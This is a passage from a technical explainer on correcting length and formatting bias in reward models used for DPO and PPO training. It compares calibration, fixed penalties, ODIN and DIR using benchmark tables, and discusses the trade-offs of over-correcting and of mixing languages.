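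Their training experiment is more informative. They scored five replies to each of about 60,000 prompts, used the best and worst as a preference pair, and trained two chat models with DPO. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were:

| Policy and reward model | Original reward | Fixed length penalty | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
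| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

Before DPO, Llama's win rate was 23.9% and Gemma's was 47.0%. Llama's replies grew from 1,967 characters to about 2,400 with the original rewards, but shrank to about 1,860 with calibrated rewards. Gemma's replies grew from 1,521 characters to between 2,106 and 2,365 with the original rewards, and to only about 1,790 with calibrated rewards.

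Calibration added 7 to 10 points, and the fixed penalty, which subtracts 0.001 per character, provided 42% to 85% of that improvement. The penalty is harder to use across reward models because their scores are on different scales. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank AlpacaEval's chat models, the same penalty had no effect on one reward model's ranking and badly distorted another's.

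These win rates all use AlpacaEval's length correction, which rests on much the same assumption as the calibrated reward, that length alone should not raise a score, so some agreement between them is built in. Scores on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following give a more independent check. The average score fell after DPO in every run, but by less with calibrated rewards. For Gemma trained with GRM, it fell from 63.7 to 55.3 with the original rewards and to 58.3 with calibrated ones.

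### Building the correction into the reward model

Other methods change how the reward model learns. *ODIN* (2024) gives it two output layers on a shared network. The sum of their scores has to predict the human choices, while extra loss terms push one score to correlate with response length and the other not to. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the remaining one.

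A correlation captures only a straight-line relationship, so a reward that rises and then falls with length can slip through. Li and colleagues use mutual information instead, which is zero only if two quantities are completely independent. Their method, DIR, adds a small classifier that looks at the reward model's internal vectors for two replies and tries to tell whether the preferred one is longer. The loss is

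$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{debiasing}},$$

where the first term is the Bradley-Terry loss and the second is an estimate of how much information the vectors contain about which reply is longer. The reward model and the classifier take turns training, so that the estimate stays accurate as the reward model changes. The classifier has to predict only "longer" or "shorter", not by how much, so the method doesn't use all of the information about length that its theory would allow.

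At the recommended setting, λ = 1, the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench fell from 0.53 to 0.47. This is a small drop for a method meant to remove length bias, although some of the remaining correlation may be there because longer responses are sometimes better.

Li and colleagues then trained two policies with PPO against DIR and four other reward models. Skywork has no length correction, PoE and ALBM target length, and InfoRM compresses the network's internal representation without singling out any bias. These are the win rates against GPT-4 Preview:

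| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: raw | Length-controlled | Llama 3 8B SFT: raw | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 29.4% | 13.2% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| PoE | 26.6% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| ALBM | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8.9% | 5.1% |
| InfoRM | 25.2% | 11.0% | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| DIR | 31.3% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 5.5% |

For the first policy, DIR scored 6.5 points higher than Skywork on the length-controlled win rate and 1.9 points higher on the raw win rate. For the second, it scored 1.5 points higher on the length-controlled rate and 0.7 points lower on the raw rate. The raw differences are within sampling error, so the evidence for DIR comes mainly from the length-controlled scores. Those scores are all far below the raw ones, which suggests that even the debiased policies wrote longer replies than GPT-4 Preview.

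DIR also raised the first policy's average accuracy on nine standard tests from 62.8 to 66.2, mostly because its score on one trivia test rose from 32.6 to 55.9. The average on the other eight tests rose by 0.9 points. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have learned that many new facts from PPO, so the policy may have learned to answer in a form that the trivia test accepts.

The method was less successful when Li and colleagues added it to DPO. On Arena-Hard, the resulting policies won 49.1% and 45.3% of comparisons with the models they started from. These rates are higher than the 44.1% and 38.6% from ordinary DPO, but neither shows an improvement over the starting model.

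Formatting biases can come from very little data. Li and colleagues built a training set that wrongly labelled bold text as better in 0.7% of pairs and a list as better in 1.4%. The ordinary reward model then chose the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. DIR brought both to within 2 points of 50%, but it needs a label for the bias in every preference pair, so a developer has to know which bias to look for.

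### When the extra length was deserved

All of these corrections depend on an assumption about how much credit length deserves. Huang and colleagues assume that true quality is, on average, independent of length. If longer replies tend to contain more useful information, which is close to Hu and colleagues' explanation for judges' preferences, that assumption is wrong and their correction removes part of the quality score.

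In the earlier example, the average reward was 1.6 points higher at 2,400 characters than at 900. If 1.0 of that reflects better content, calibration should remove only 0.6, which would cut the longer reply's lead from 0.8 to 0.2. Full calibration removes all 1.6 and puts the longer reply 0.8 behind, so the policy would learn from the wrong preference. It's impossible to tell from the scored replies alone how much of the 1.6 is deserved, because the averages would be the same either way.

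Li and colleagues found this tradeoff when they strengthened the correction. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong reply is more elaborate, from 47.9% to 64.4%. But the reward model also began to wrongly prefer some short replies, and its accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.9% to 74.9%. The overall score improved by less than a point, and accuracy on RewardBench dropped sharply.

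Huang and colleagues let the developer subtract only a fraction of the estimated bonus, but the same fraction applies to a request for a one-line answer and a request for a full essay. Estimating the average reward separately for different kinds of prompt would help, as long as each group contains enough replies.

These experiments measure length effects on English benchmarks, and applying the same calibration to several languages at once could introduce a new bias. Zhou and colleagues found that reward models can give higher scores in languages with less text on the web, and some of those languages need fewer characters to express the same content. Suppose Korean replies average 300 characters and receive an average reward of 6, while English replies average 900 characters and receive an average reward of 4 whatever their length. In a combined dataset, most replies near 300 characters are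 Korean, so the average reward at that length is close to 6. Calibration would then subtract about 6 from a short English reply and 4 from a long one, giving the long reply a new 2-point advantage. Estimating the averages separately for each language avoids this error, and Huang and colleagues found that a few hundred scored replies are enough to help.
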